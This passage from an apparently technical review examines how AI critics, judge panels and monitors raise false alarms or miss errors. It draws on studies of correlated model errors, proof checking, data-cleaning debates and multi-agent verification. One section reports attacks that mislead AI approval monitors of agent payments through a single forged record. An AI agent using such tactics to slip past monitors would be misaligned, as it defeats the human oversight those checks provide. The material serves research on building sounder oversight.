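| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Correlation between the critics' verdicts does the most damage to the unanimity rule, because its high precision depends on all three critics rarely raising a false alarm on the same item. The "any" rule, which flags an item if at least one critic does, raises fewer false alarms as the correlation rises but also catches fewer errors.

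A second critic's own accuracy is a poor guide to what it adds. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the chance that two checks both miss an error is the first check's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on the errors the first missed. The same calculation applies to false alarms when both critics must agree to flag an item. If each critic independently flags 20% of correct items, the combined false-alarm rate is 4%. If the second instead flags 80% of the correct items the first flagged, the combined rate is 16%.

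Researchers often summarise this overlap as an effective number of votes. For n critics whose mistakes have an average correlation ρ, it is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The effective size of a panel is the number of independent critics whose average error rate would vary as much as the panel's does. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, to choose the better of two responses. The average correlation between judges was 0.206, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. This figure measures how much independent information the votes contain, but it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be or mean that three or four of the judges could replace the ten.

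*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found more overlap among nine larger models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two related tasks, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

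Some of the nine models' shared mistakes may be defensible minority readings, because Kohli took the most common answer among 100 people as correct and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. The best judge was also chosen after the results were known. But the pattern is similar in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a multiple-choice test from 2026. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5%, and models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

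These three studies are good evidence that models' mistakes overlap. But none of them measures false alarms and misses separately, so we can't infer from them how much a vote among critics would reduce false alarms.

### Copies of one model

The simplest panel is one model run several times. Taking a majority vote across the runs removes the model's random errors but not the ones it makes consistently. Suppose the model flags 20% of correct items. If every correct item has the same 20% chance of being flagged on each run, a majority over many runs will flag almost none of them. If the model instead flags the same 20% of items on every run, the majority will flag those items too, however many runs there are.

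Training copies of a model separately doesn't make their mistakes independent. Hossain and colleagues compared two versions of a Qwen judge that differed only in the random seed used in training. The two versions' mistakes had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and adding the second version raised the effective number of votes by only 0.11.

Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee independent mistakes either. In the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one test set, but the correlation between their mistakes was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their mistakes were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate models tend to share more of their mistakes.

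Adding weaker models to a panel can make its votes much more independent but only slightly more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six frontier models, the effective number of votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three frontier models from different companies had only 1.4 effective votes but reached 93.3% accuracy.

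### One objection rejects the proof

In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote discards a right answer given by only one model, whereas the "any" rule acts on a single objection, whether it is right or wrong. Researchers who check mathematical proofs call the "any" rule pessimistic verification. Adding a reading to a set can add a flag but never remove one, so, as *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) explains, recall tends to rise with the number of readings and precision tends to fall.

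Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested three versions of pessimistic verification. The first repeats the same check of the whole proof. The second splits the proof into short pieces and asks the model to check each one closely, with the full proof as context. The third, which they call progressive, checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and stops after any round that finds an error. With three rounds, it makes at most seven checks.

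The study used 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems and counted only those with full marks as correct. For GPT-5-mini, the paper's table leaves out the recall of the single check, but its combined score implies about 66%.

| Method | Recall | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 66% | 8.3% | 1.8 | +0.49 |
| Progressive, up to seven checks | 81.6% | 15.0% | 1.9 | +0.07 |

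Most of the change comes from a lower threshold for calling a proof faulty. If 10% of the proofs were faulty, the progressive method would catch about 16 more errors per 1,000 proofs but raise about 60 more false alarms, lowering precision from 0.47 to 0.38. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the use. A team that wants to publish a proof may gladly read four needless objections to find one more real error.

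The rise in false alarms is much smaller than independent checks would produce. The clearest evidence comes from the simple version on a subset of 300 solutions, where a single reading flagged 7.7% of the correct ones. Twelve independent readings at that rate would reject 62% of correct proofs. Huang and colleagues report a combined score of 0.87 for twelve readings, which is possible only if those readings rejected at most 23% of correct proofs. GPT-5-mini must therefore have repeatedly flagged the same correct proofs. This overlap weakens majority voting among copies of one model, but it also keeps pessimistic verification from rejecting most correct proofs.

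In one study, majority voting over repeated readings made almost no difference. The study attributes this to the difficulty of finding errors. If a model notices a subtle flaw in only one reading out of four, the other readings will usually outvote that one.

Some of the added false alarms may be real errors that the graders missed. Huang and colleagues reviewed a sample of these false alarms by hand.

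| Critic | Critical error in the proof | Minor error | Unfounded objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

If the sample is typical, GPT-5-mini raised a clearly unfounded objection to only about 3% of the proofs labelled correct. But the samples are small, and the reviewers were testing their own method. They also reviewed only flags from the progressive method, so the same correction might lower the single check's false-alarm rate by a similar proportion. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, nearly all the flags reviewed were unfounded. The "any" rule therefore suits a critic whose lone objections are usually right, which a team can check by reading a few dozen of them.

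### Counting sources instead of votes

Critics can also share mistakes because they read the same evidence. If three models check a payment against one forged invoice, all three may approve it. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) tested a rule designed for this problem.

In his experiment, an AI agent proposed a payment, and twelve critics, which he calls monitors, checked the recipient, account, amount and reference number. Four small open-weight models each served as three of the monitors. Every monitor saw the request and the proposed payment but only one of three records: the invoice email, the company's own record of the vendor, or the vendor's website. Blocking a correct payment counts here as a false alarm, and approving a fraudulent one counts as a miss. The payments were invented, and many of the tests included attempts to mislead the monitors in either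 direction.

Zanolini compared rules that count approvals with a source rule, which approves a payment if monitors reading at least two different records approve it. He set the hypotheses and success criteria before collecting the main data, and chose the best counting rule on separate training data. On new tests, the source rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments and the best counting rule blocked 7.4%. The two rules were equally safe against fraud.

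The source rule can be more lenient than a vote count without letting more fraud through. Four monitors read each record, so one false record can produce four mistaken approvals, and a rule that only counts votes must require at least five. Any five approvals come from at least two records, so every payment that passes the vote count also passes the source rule. The source rule also accepts a payment with only two approvals if they rest on different records, even if the other ten monitors object.

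That leniency would be dangerous if monitors often approved frauds for reasons unrelated to the record they read. In Zanolini's tests, every attack that reliably won approval for a fraud worked through a single record and affected only the monitors that read it. Mistaken objections were much more widespread across models and records, so objections were weaker evidence than approvals from separate records. Pessimistic verification assumes the opposite, that an objection is more informative than an approval.

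The correct payments included some with attempts to get them blocked, so the two percentages are not everyday false-alarm rates. The method also needs separate records, which critics reading the same proof do not have. Wang and colleagues cite the payments result to argue that a second judge helps most when it reads evidence the worker did not use. In their own study of 95 failed multi-agent runs, 72% contained evidence against the error before they failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, so these figures are rough.

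The source rule also failed a stricter test that Zanolini had set in advance. In one attempt to block correct payments, only the monitors of a single record still approved, and no rule based on the twelve verdicts could then both approve every correct payment and stop every fraud. Adding a thirteenth monitor, an ordinary program that compared the payment's details with the company's vendor record, solved this problem for the attacks he had measured, because misleading text could not change its verdict.

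## When does a separate critic remove false alarms, and when does it add them?

A voting rule counts flags without weighing the reasons for them. In a debate, one model can challenge another's flags, and the other can withdraw them. That should reduce false alarms if the challenges are usually right, but it may increase them if the challenges are often wrong and the other model withdraws its flags anyway.

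In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, Parmar, Mehta and colleagues at Meta (2026) found that a separate critic sometimes removed false alarms and sometimes added them in data cleaning, which involves finding and fixing mistakes in tables. In their debates, a generator proposes a list of faulty cells or cleaning steps. A separate critic, told to look for errors, checks each item against the table and replies "accept", "reject" or "revise", citing its evidence. The generator then revises its list. The debate runs for up to three rounds, without a judge. The researchers compared each debate with the same model working alone.

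### Finding faulty cells

The first task used 100 tables from Data.gov, the US government's open-data site, with typos, missing values and other errors inserted. The data come from earlier research on detecting errors in many tables at once, in which *MaTElDa* (Ahmadi, Speckmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced a detector that learns partly from unlabelled data. The table shows the results for Claude 4 Sonnet.

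| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tokens per table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.279 | 0.172 | 0.191 | 4,539 |
| With a critic | 0.685 | 0.441 | 0.465 | 28,558 |

At these rates, the model working alone would find 172 of every 1,000 faulty cells and raise about 444 false alarms. With a critic, it would find 441 and raise about 203. These counts are rough because the published figures seem to be averages over tables, but missed errors and false alarms both clearly became rarer. A change of threshold alone could not reduce both, so the debate improved discrimination between faulty and correct cells.

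Parmar and colleagues attribute the higher precision to pruning, in which the critic challenges flags on correct cells and the generator drops them. Pruning can explain the fall in false alarms but not the rise in recall, because removing flags never adds a hit. In the example, even perfect pruning would leave 172 hits and an F1 of about 0.29, while the counts for the debate give about 0.54. Most of the improvement in F1 therefore depended on newly found errors. The critic may have found some of these, since its prompt template also includes an instruction to find missed issues. The generator may also have found more errors when it revised its list.

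The gain was large in large part because the baseline was poor. Alone, Claude missed more than four-fifths of the errors, and nearly three-quarters of its flags were wrong. On another set of tables from the same collection, it scored an F1 of 0.301 alone, and the same style of critic added 18.5 points instead of 27. On a separate set of error-detection questions, it scored 0.82 alone and 0.84 with debate, a difference that was not statistically significant.

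Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 rose from 0.078 to 0.388 with a critic, the largest gain of the four models, but its baseline was misleading. When the model worked alone, 87 of its 100 answers scored zero because the scoring program could not read their format. Stricter formatting instructions raised its F1 to 0.374 without a critic, only 0.014 below its score with one. Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek R1 each gained about 0.07 with a critic, from baselines of about 0.15.

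Parmar and colleagues did not compare the debate with a conventional detector such as the one Ahmadi and colleagues built. Plazotta and Klettke point out in *Can LLMs Serve as a Data Error Detection Engine?* that conventional methods often need domain-specific knowledge or several processing steps. A language model may therefore still be more convenient. But a large improvement on a weak single model does not show that the debate is a good detector, and it still missed more than half of the errors. On 15 tables of 10,000 rows, Claude's gain from debate shrank to 10 points, and Qwen3 and DeepSeek scored close to zero with or without a critic.

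### Writing a cleaning workflow

The second task was to write a workflow, a sequence of steps such as splitting a column of full names or putting dates into one format. A false alarm here is a step that cleans a column that has nothing wrong with it.

On 100 of these tasks, an adversarial critic lowered Claude's precision in choosing columns from 0.461 to 0.353, while recall stayed at about 0.79. For every 100 columns that needed cleaning, the model working alone would choose about 79 of them, plus about 92 that did not need cleaning. With the critic, it would still choose about 79 that needed cleaning, but about 145 that did not.

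Transcripts of 50 tasks suggest how this happens. The adversarial critic made an average of 23.5 points per task, and the generator agreed with 95.3% of them. Debate lengthened workflows from 10.3 steps to 13.3, but 51.9% of the steps it added did not address a real problem in the data. Since recall did not rise, most of the useful additions must have concerned columns that the generator had already chosen.

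A generator that accepts nearly all of a critic's objections carries the critic's false alarms into the finished work, a problem Parmar and colleagues call critique-induced confusion. Similarly, *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* reports that when models debate questions with a single answer, they often abandon correct answers after reading another model's reasoning, because they favour agreement.

The harm was less clear on the workflow experiments' main measure, the share of steps that refer to an existing column. Debate lowered this share from 0.871 to 0.855 for Claude and by 13 to 16 points for the other three models, but none of these drops was significant after correction for multiple tests. Claude's cleaned tables were about as accurate with a critic (89.9% of cells right) as without one (89.4%). The number of perfect workflows rose from 22 to 28 out of 50 with the critic, but two workflows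 failed completely, while none had without it.

### Rescue and damage

Parmar and colleagues predict which outcome a debate will have by comparing how many wrong items it corrects with how many right items it makes wrong. Their formula uses three probabilities: p_g, that the generator gets an item right; p_c, that the critic judges an item correctly; and p_r, that the generator repairs a wrong item once the critic has caught it.

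| | Critic judges the item correctly | Critic misjudges the item |
|---|---|---|
| Item is right | stays right | becomes wrong |
| Item is wrong | becomes right with probability p_r | stays wrong |

Only two cells change the result. A rescue needs a wrong item, a correct judgement and a successful repair, so its probability is (1 − p_g)·p_c·p_r. Damage needs a right item and a mistaken judgement, which has probability p_g·(1 − p_c). Debate therefore helps when

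(1 − p_g)·p_c·p_r > p_g·(1 − p_c).

Suppose the critic is right 80% of the time (p_c = 0.8) and every repair succeeds (p_r = 1). If the generator starts with 19% of 1,000 items right, the debate corrects 648 of the 810 wrong items and makes 38 of the 190 right ones wrong, so accuracy rises from 19% to 80%. If the generator starts with 90% right, debate with the same critic corrects 80 of the 100 wrong items but makes 180 of the 900 right ones wrong, so accuracy falls from 90% to 80%.

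Both cases end at 80% because a generator that follows every verdict and can make every repair ends up exactly as accurate as its critic. With perfect repairs, the critic therefore helps whenever its accuracy, p_c, exceeds the generator's, p_g. When repairs are harder, p_c must exceed p_g by more. If the generator repairs only one in five caught errors, the rough value Parmar and colleagues assume for open-ended writing, the 80% critic helps only a generator that starts below about 44% accuracy.

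The calculation assumes that the generator accepts every point. If it accepts only a fixed share at random, rescue and damage shrink by the same proportion and the condition doesn't change. In a workflow, one bad change can also affect later steps, which adds to the damage.

This accounting matches the split between confidence and critique that Yang and colleagues use for self-correction, but adds the critic's accuracy as a cause. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, use an equivalent rule to decide when a model should keep revising. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, and Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, also separate repaired answers from spoiled ones. Reitich calculates a limit for good generators. If 95% of the answers are right at the start, even repairing every wrong answer can't make up for spoiling more than one right answer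 in 19.

### Separate rates for the two mistakes

The condition gives the critic a single accuracy, p_c, for both faulty and correct items. That amounts to assuming that its recall is p_c and its false-alarm rate is 1 − p_c. Real critics are rarely so balanced, as the earlier comparisons on mathematics and code showed. With a separate recall R and false-alarm rate F, debate helps when

(1 − p_g)·R·p_r > p_g·F.

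The three critics below all have an average accuracy of 80% over faulty and correct items. The last two columns show how much each critic would change the generator's accuracy if every repair succeeded.

| Critic | R | F | Generator starts at 19% | Generator starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.80 | 0.20 | +61 points | −10 points |
| Flags freely | 0.95 | 0.35 | +70 points | −22 points |
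| Flags rarely | 0.65 | 0.05 | +52 points | +2 points |

The critic that flags freely is the most useful on poor work, but it does serious damage to good work, which only the critic that seldom flags anything improves. A single accuracy figure would be enough if every repair succeeded and the figure came from work with the same share of errors as the work being checked. When repairs can fail, we need to know the critic's detection rate and false-alarm rate separately.

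Parmar and colleagues report the necessary counts for one task, in which the model fills in missing values. Claude working alone answered 38 of 50 questions correctly. Debate made seven of those answers wrong (a damage rate of 18%) and corrected one of the 12 wrong ones (a rescue rate of 8%), so accuracy fell from 76% to 64%. To break even, debate would have had to correct seven of the 12. The sample is small, and the fall was not statistically significant.

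Reitich tested one model's effect on another's answers using 500 arithmetic problems. Each model solved the problems, then solved them again after reading the other model's worked solutions. These solutions were not critiques, but they can likewise repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one. After reading Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Even correcting all 81 would not have made up for the loss. Mistral, the weaker model, gained much more from reading Llama's solutions. It corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled only 10 of its 173 right ones, raising its accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%.

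### How strong the evidence for the condition is

Parmar and colleagues report that their condition predicted whether debate would help or hurt on all nine task types. This is a weak test because they did not measure the critic's accuracy on each task. They rated it "high" if the critic could look up the answer in the table and "low" if the critic had to use judgement, and they assigned the repair probability by task type.

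Such ratings are often too coarse to predict whether debate will help. In entity matching, where the model decides whether two records describe the same thing, Claude working alone was right 98% of the time. With perfect repairs, the condition predicts that debate will help only if the critic's accuracy is above 98%. A rating of "high" covers both a critic with 99% accuracy, which would help, and one with 95% accuracy, which would do harm.

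The nine correct predictions are also less decisive than they seem, because five of the nine effects were not statistically significant and their direction could be due to chance. They also exclude a tenth task, locating a single error. The ratings favoured debate there too, but accuracy was 67.2% without a critic and 67.4% with one.

For the faulty cells, the result depends on what counts as an item. Parmar and colleagues set p_g to the generator's F1, 0.19, in their table of predictions, but use its precision, 0.279, elsewhere. Precision makes sense if the items are the generator's flags, but then the condition covers only pruning, not missed errors. If every cell is an item, the generator would be right about most of them even if it flagged nothing. With 5% of cells faulty, Claude's rates when working alone would make it right on roughly 94% of cells, and the critic would have to be more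 accurate than that.

To show that the critic was more accurate than the generator at finding faulty cells, Parmar and colleagues also use the precision of the finished debate, 0.685, as a stand-in for the critic's accuracy. This check is circular because the critic's greater accuracy is supposed to predict the debate's improvement.

Another check has a similar weakness. Parmar and colleagues expected debate to do more harm where the generator was already accurate, and they found a modest correlation in that direction across 100 workflow tasks (r = −0.25). But the change is the score after debate minus the score before it, so random variation in the first score produces a negative correlation by itself. A workflow that starts with a perfect score also cannot improve.

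The researchers then applied the condition to 19 published comparisons and report no false positives. This cannot mean that every predicted benefit appeared, since they acknowledge that some tasks with favourable ratings showed no effect. They also rated the critic's accuracy in these studies as "high" or "low". The pattern is plausible, since debate tended to help with arithmetic, chess rules and code, where a critic can check an answer, but it does not test the formula's numbers.

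*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 forum post, supports the basic idea more directly. It uses code and logic problems to compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent. Debate improved the judge's verdicts by 14 to 16 points of macro-F1 (the average F1 over the possible verdicts) in three of five pairs of models, and made almost no difference in the other two. The gain depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling if the proposed answer was right. All five pairs had a debater that was better at checking answers than at solving problems, so having one was not enough to make debate help.

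### Six ways to instruct the critic

A critic with less aggressive instructions might invent fewer errors, so Parmar and colleagues tried six sets of instructions. In the adversarial version, the critic had to challenge every claim. Another version removed the adversarial language, a third limited the critic to factual checks, and a fourth presented it as a constructive collaborator. The fifth gave it a checklist, and the sixth gave it hardly any instructions. The table shows the change in points compared with the model working alone.

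| Instructions | Workflow steps on existing columns | Missing values filled in correctly | Faulty cells, F1 | Tables in the faulty-cell test | Error-detection questions, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | −6.7 | −2.0 | +18.5 | 100 | −2.0 |
| Adversarial language removed | −7.4 | −3.0 | +21.9 | 20 | +1.0 |
| Factual checks | −2.9 | −1.5 | +12.3 | 100 | +1.0 |
| Constructive | −2.8 | −1.5 | +27.2 | 20 | +4.0 |
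| Checklist | +1.2 | −10.5 | +12.6 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Minimal | +1.1 | −6.5 | +22.6 | 20 | −16.0 |

All six versions helped Claude find faulty cells. The constructive critic looks best, but the three largest gains came from the three versions tested on only 20 tables, so the ranking is unreliable. On the separate error-detection questions, where the single model was already fairly good, two versions lowered the score, one by 16 points. Adding a critic therefore does not always improve error detection.

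Parmar and colleagues conclude that the type of task, not the wording, causes the confusion. Every version did lower accuracy at filling in missing values, but for workflows their own figures show a large effect of wording. The adversarial critic made 23.5 comments per task and the checklist critic made 3.0. Precision in choosing columns was 0.461 for the model alone, 0.353 with the adversarial critic and 0.512 with the checklist critic, while recall hardly changed. For every 100 columns that needed cleaning, the adversarial critic would add about 53 unnecessary choices and the checklist critic would remove about 17.

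The same checklist did the most harm when the task was to fill in missing values. It included a check that a value already appeared in the table, which is sensible for existing data but not for a missing value. The critic rejected 66.3% of the valid answers for this reason. A team that reuses a critic's instructions on a new task would need to measure the critic's false-alarm rate again.

### Is a second model necessary?

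A debate uses more computation than a single answer and gives the model more chances to find errors. To test whether extra attempts explain the gain on faulty cells, Parmar and colleagues ran Claude five times on each table and kept the cells that a majority of the runs flagged. Precision was 0.268 and recall was 0.158, both slightly lower than for one run.

This rules out majority voting as an explanation, but not every benefit of extra attempts. A majority vote discards an error that only one or two runs found, so it is a poor test of whether extra attempts can raise recall. Keeping every cell that at least one run flagged would have been a closer comparison. That rule would probably not have matched the debate, since any two runs shared about two-thirds of the cells that either of them flagged. It would also have added false alarms. The researchers also did not ask one model to look again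 for errors it had missed, and the five runs used less than half as many tokens as the debate.

For the workflows, they tested whether tools could replace the second model. They gave Claude a sandbox, a closed environment where it could run Python code on the table, and asked it to check and revise its own workflow. In other tests, a separate critic used the same sandbox. Each score is the share of steps that refer to an existing column.

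| Set-up | Claude 4 Sonnet | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.814 | 0.907 |
| Alone, checking its own work with code | 0.801 | not tested |
| Separate critic, text only | 0.743 | 0.793 |
| Separate critic with code | 0.817 | 0.930 |
| Separate critic with code, evidence required | 0.867 | not tested |

In the last set-up, the generator accepted only criticism that cited specific evidence in the data. This was the only set-up to beat Claude working alone by a significant margin, 5.3 points.

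A separate critic may matter less than Parmar and colleagues suggest. They conclude that it is essential because self-checking with the same tools did not help, but their best debate setup added both a second model and the evidence rule. Without the rule, a separate critic with code scored 0.817, close to the 0.801 for self-checking. Adding the rule raised the critic's score to 0.867. They did not test self-checking with a similar rule.

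Other evidence for separating the two roles is mixed. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often fail to correct an error in their own output but correct the same kind of error when it comes from outside. Adding the word "Wait" after the model's own mistake also prompted many corrections, so using a second model is not the only way to fix the problem. Every output in the comparison contained an error, so these results measure missed errors, not false alarms.

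*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) separated the reviewer from the writer by starting a new session without the earlier conversation. It tested this on 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts with 150 inserted errors. Review in a new session had an F1 of 28.6%, which was not significantly different from the 27.1% for one review in the original session but clearly higher than the 21.7% for a second review in that session. A new session may therefore help mainly by avoiding the damage that repeated self-review can do.

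### Criticism that has to cite evidence

Evidence gating, the rule in the best workflow set-up, is meant to let the generator reject bad criticism without ignoring good criticism. An objection that step 3 refers to an "inspection_date" column that the table lacks is easier to confirm than a general complaint that the workflow is incomplete. Some proof-checking systems also require specific, checkable evidence.

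With the adversarial text-only critic, the rule reduced the generator's acceptance rate from 95.3% of points to 60.3%, and the average workflow shrank from 13.3 steps to 9.4. The benefit depends on which points the generator rejects. Suppose 50 of 100 points are sound. A generator that accepts 60 at random would accept about 30 sound points and 30 unfounded ones, the same mix as before. One that recognises good evidence could accept all 50 sound points and only 10 unfounded ones. Parmar and colleagues report that the generator mostly rejected unfounded points, but they do not give separate acceptance rates for sound and unfounded points. Without code, no combination of the rule and a critic was significantly better than the model alone.

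Letting the critic run code addresses the cause more directly, because the critic can test an objection before raising it. With code execution, debate no longer harmed either model. Qwen3 recovered without an evidence rule, perhaps because it already accepted only about 60% of the critic's points.

The score in these tests makes the problem look harder than it is, though, because it counts steps that refer to an existing column, and a few lines of ordinary code could reject every other step without a critic. It is harder to judge whether an existing column needs cleaning. Parmar and colleagues give no column precision for the critics with code, so the 5.3-point gain does not show that evidence gating removed the unnecessary cleaning.

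Evidence from running code can also be wrong. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes a correct solution to a programming exercise that passed both the public and the hidden tests. A self-correction system had generated more tests from an unreliable reference program, and one of them raised a false alarm by reporting a failure. *ExeCRE* proposes estimating the reliability of each reference program and discarding the tests from any that score below 0.95. This substantially reduced the number of correct programs that received misleading criticism.

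An evidence rule is even weaker when it appears only in the critic's instructions. The critic prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) allows a flag only for a specific factual mistake or logical fallacy, but a critic can meet that requirement by inventing a specific mistake. The models in Jin and Chen's study often did this when they rejected correct code.

Additional text from another model does not replace evidence. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 programs it had written that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them, and 100 when the request also included supporting material written by Mistral. Because all the programs were correct at the start, the comparison measures only the damage, not how the extra material might affect faulty programs.

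A gate can also act earlier, by deciding which answers to review. The condition suggests this could work, because a smaller share of doubtful answers are already right, so the review has fewer correct answers to make wrong. Zhang tested the idea on self-correction, using small classifiers to select answers based on signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, reviewing every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective review raised it to 86.0%.

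Zhang treats these results as exploratory because it is not clear from the records that all the test data were independent of the choice of classifier. Selection by the classifier can also block useful changes. On a test of causal reasoning, reviewing every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but accuracy stayed at 56.1% when the classifier was used.

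## Do assigned roles reduce false alarms?

Developers of multi-agent systems often give each agent a role such as prosecutor, defender or fact-checker. In the best-controlled comparison, adding a defender sharply reduced false alarms but also made the system miss more errors, mostly because it raised the threshold for flagging. The one large improvement in telling errors from correct answers came from a system that assigned roles but also made up to 25 times as many calls to the model and used a new rule for reaching a verdict.

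### Four things called a role

A role can be a side to defend, a task, a persona or a place in the speaking order, and each could affect false alarms differently.

An agent with an assigned side has to argue for it, even if it would have reached a different conclusion alone. When the work is correct, the defender can rebut invented errors, but the accuser still has to find something to object to. Chen, Niu and colleagues soften this pressure by telling debaters to adopt their opponent's valid points. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the critic chooses whether to agree with the proposed answer, so its choice already gives the judge some evidence.

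Asking a finder for every possible problem should lower the system's threshold for reporting an error, and adding a defender should raise it. An assigned task can also help the system tell errors from correct work if it leads an agent to make a check it would otherwise skip, such as trying a formula on its extreme cases.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes a "skeptic" agent that challenges weak reasoning and looks for inconsistencies. Such an agent will tend to add flags if it challenges the work under review, and to remove them if it challenges another agent's flags. The same set-up has an "evidence reader" with supporting text that other agents may lack, so the roles differ in the evidence available to them as well as in their tasks.

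A persona is an identity assigned to an agent, such as an experienced doctor. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) presents personas as a way to cover more perspectives and offset individual biases. Personas could make a vote more reliable if they led agents to raise different false alarms. But a persona adds no knowledge, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. *TRACE* (2026) argues that an added agent helps only to the extent that it is independent of the others, and does not settle when personas make agents more independent.

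Speaking order can change how much weight an argument gets. If later arguments count for more, letting the defender speak last should reduce false alarms and increase misses.

### Five ways to check a mathematical answer

In AEGIS-D, five agents with different tasks check answers to competition mathematics problems. Sun, Xu and colleagues report a precision of 92.5% in *When Wrong Answers Look Right*, compared with 55.1% for a single judge. They count an accepted answer as a positive, so precision here is the share of accepted answers that were correct. They also report that false positives fell about eightfold, but these were wrong answers that were accepted, which in error detection are missed errors.

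*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports how many correct answers were wrongly rejected in what is evidently the same experiment, since the test set, the results and three of the authors match. The test had 195 proposed answers to 58 problems, with one correct answer per problem and 137 wrong answers. The single judge and all five agents were GPT-5.2, so the roles differed only in their instructions. One agent checked the algebra, one checked whether each theorem applied, one solved the problem independently, one examined boundary cases, and one tested the answer by numerical or symbolic calculation.

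Each agent listed ways the answer could fail, made its own check and considered the strongest opposing argument. It then voted that the evidence supported the answer, that the evidence refuted it, or that the reasoning was insufficient but not refuted. In each of up to five rounds, the agents saw the current votes and unresolved disagreements, and each had to answer an opposing claim and make a new check. The system accepted an answer only if at least three agents voted that the evidence supported it.

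The table gives averages over three runs, with a rejected answer counted as a flag.

| | Single judge | AEGIS-D |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, out of 137 wrong answers | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| False alarms, out of 58 correct answers | 27.7 | 21.0 |
| Recall | 82% | 98% |
| False-alarm rate | 48% | 36% |
| Precision of flags | 80% | 86% |
| d′ | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| c | −0.43 | −0.83 |

AEGIS-D reduced false alarms much less than it reduced misses, and it still rejected more than a third of the correct answers. But discrimination improved. If d′ had stayed at 1.0, lowering the threshold enough to reach 98% recall would have raised the false-alarm rate to about 85%. How much false alarms fell is uncertain, because all three runs used the same 58 correct answers.

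A team collecting reliable problems for training or testing may not mind losing some correct answers. The loss matters more when most answers are correct. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the single judge would catch 41 of them and reject about 453 correct answers. AEGIS-D would catch 49 and reject about 344, so the precision of its flags would be about 0.12, compared with 0.08 for the single judge.

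The acceptance rule probably adds false alarms, because it rejects an answer that two agents support if the other three cannot settle the matter, even though no agent has found an error. It makes flagging easier by requiring evidence for approval, whereas the rule Parmar and colleagues used for data cleaning made flagging harder by requiring evidence for criticism. Cheng and colleagues trace the remaining false alarms to solutions that were hard to check, incorrect mathematical objections, and mixed evidence that fell short of the threshold. Only the incorrect objections are invented errors, and Cheng and colleagues do not report how many there were.

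Sun and colleagues tried to separate the causes with a 2×2 experiment that varied the roles and the acceptance rule independently. After allowing for repeated checking, they attribute most of the remaining fall in false positives to the roles and the rule together. "False positives" here means missed errors, so the result does not show that roles reduced false alarms.

Repeated checking could also explain much of the headline gain. If five judges with the single judge's error rates voted by majority, and their mistakes were independent, they would miss about 6 wrong answers instead of 25, and about 84% of the answers they accepted would be correct. They would still reject about 27 of the 58 correct answers, compared with 21 for AEGIS-D. Real runs of one model make many of the same mistakes, so a vote would probably prevent fewer misses than this, and its effect on false alarms could be larger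 or smaller.

### A courtroom for code

In *Let the Trial Begin*, Widyasari, Ang and colleagues (2025) used task roles in VulTrial, a system that looks for security vulnerabilities in code. A "security researcher" lists possible vulnerabilities in a function, and a "code author" refutes each one or proposes a fix. A moderator summarises both sides, and a review board gives the verdict. The system flags a function only if the board judges at least one vulnerability to be valid, severe and in need of an immediate fix.

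The test used 435 pairs of C or C++ functions. Each pair had a vulnerable function and a safe one that shared at least 80% of their text. Widyasari and colleagues mainly report the share of pairs in which a system judged both functions correctly. With GPT-4o in every role, the courtroom raised this share from 9.2% for a single critic to 18.6%.

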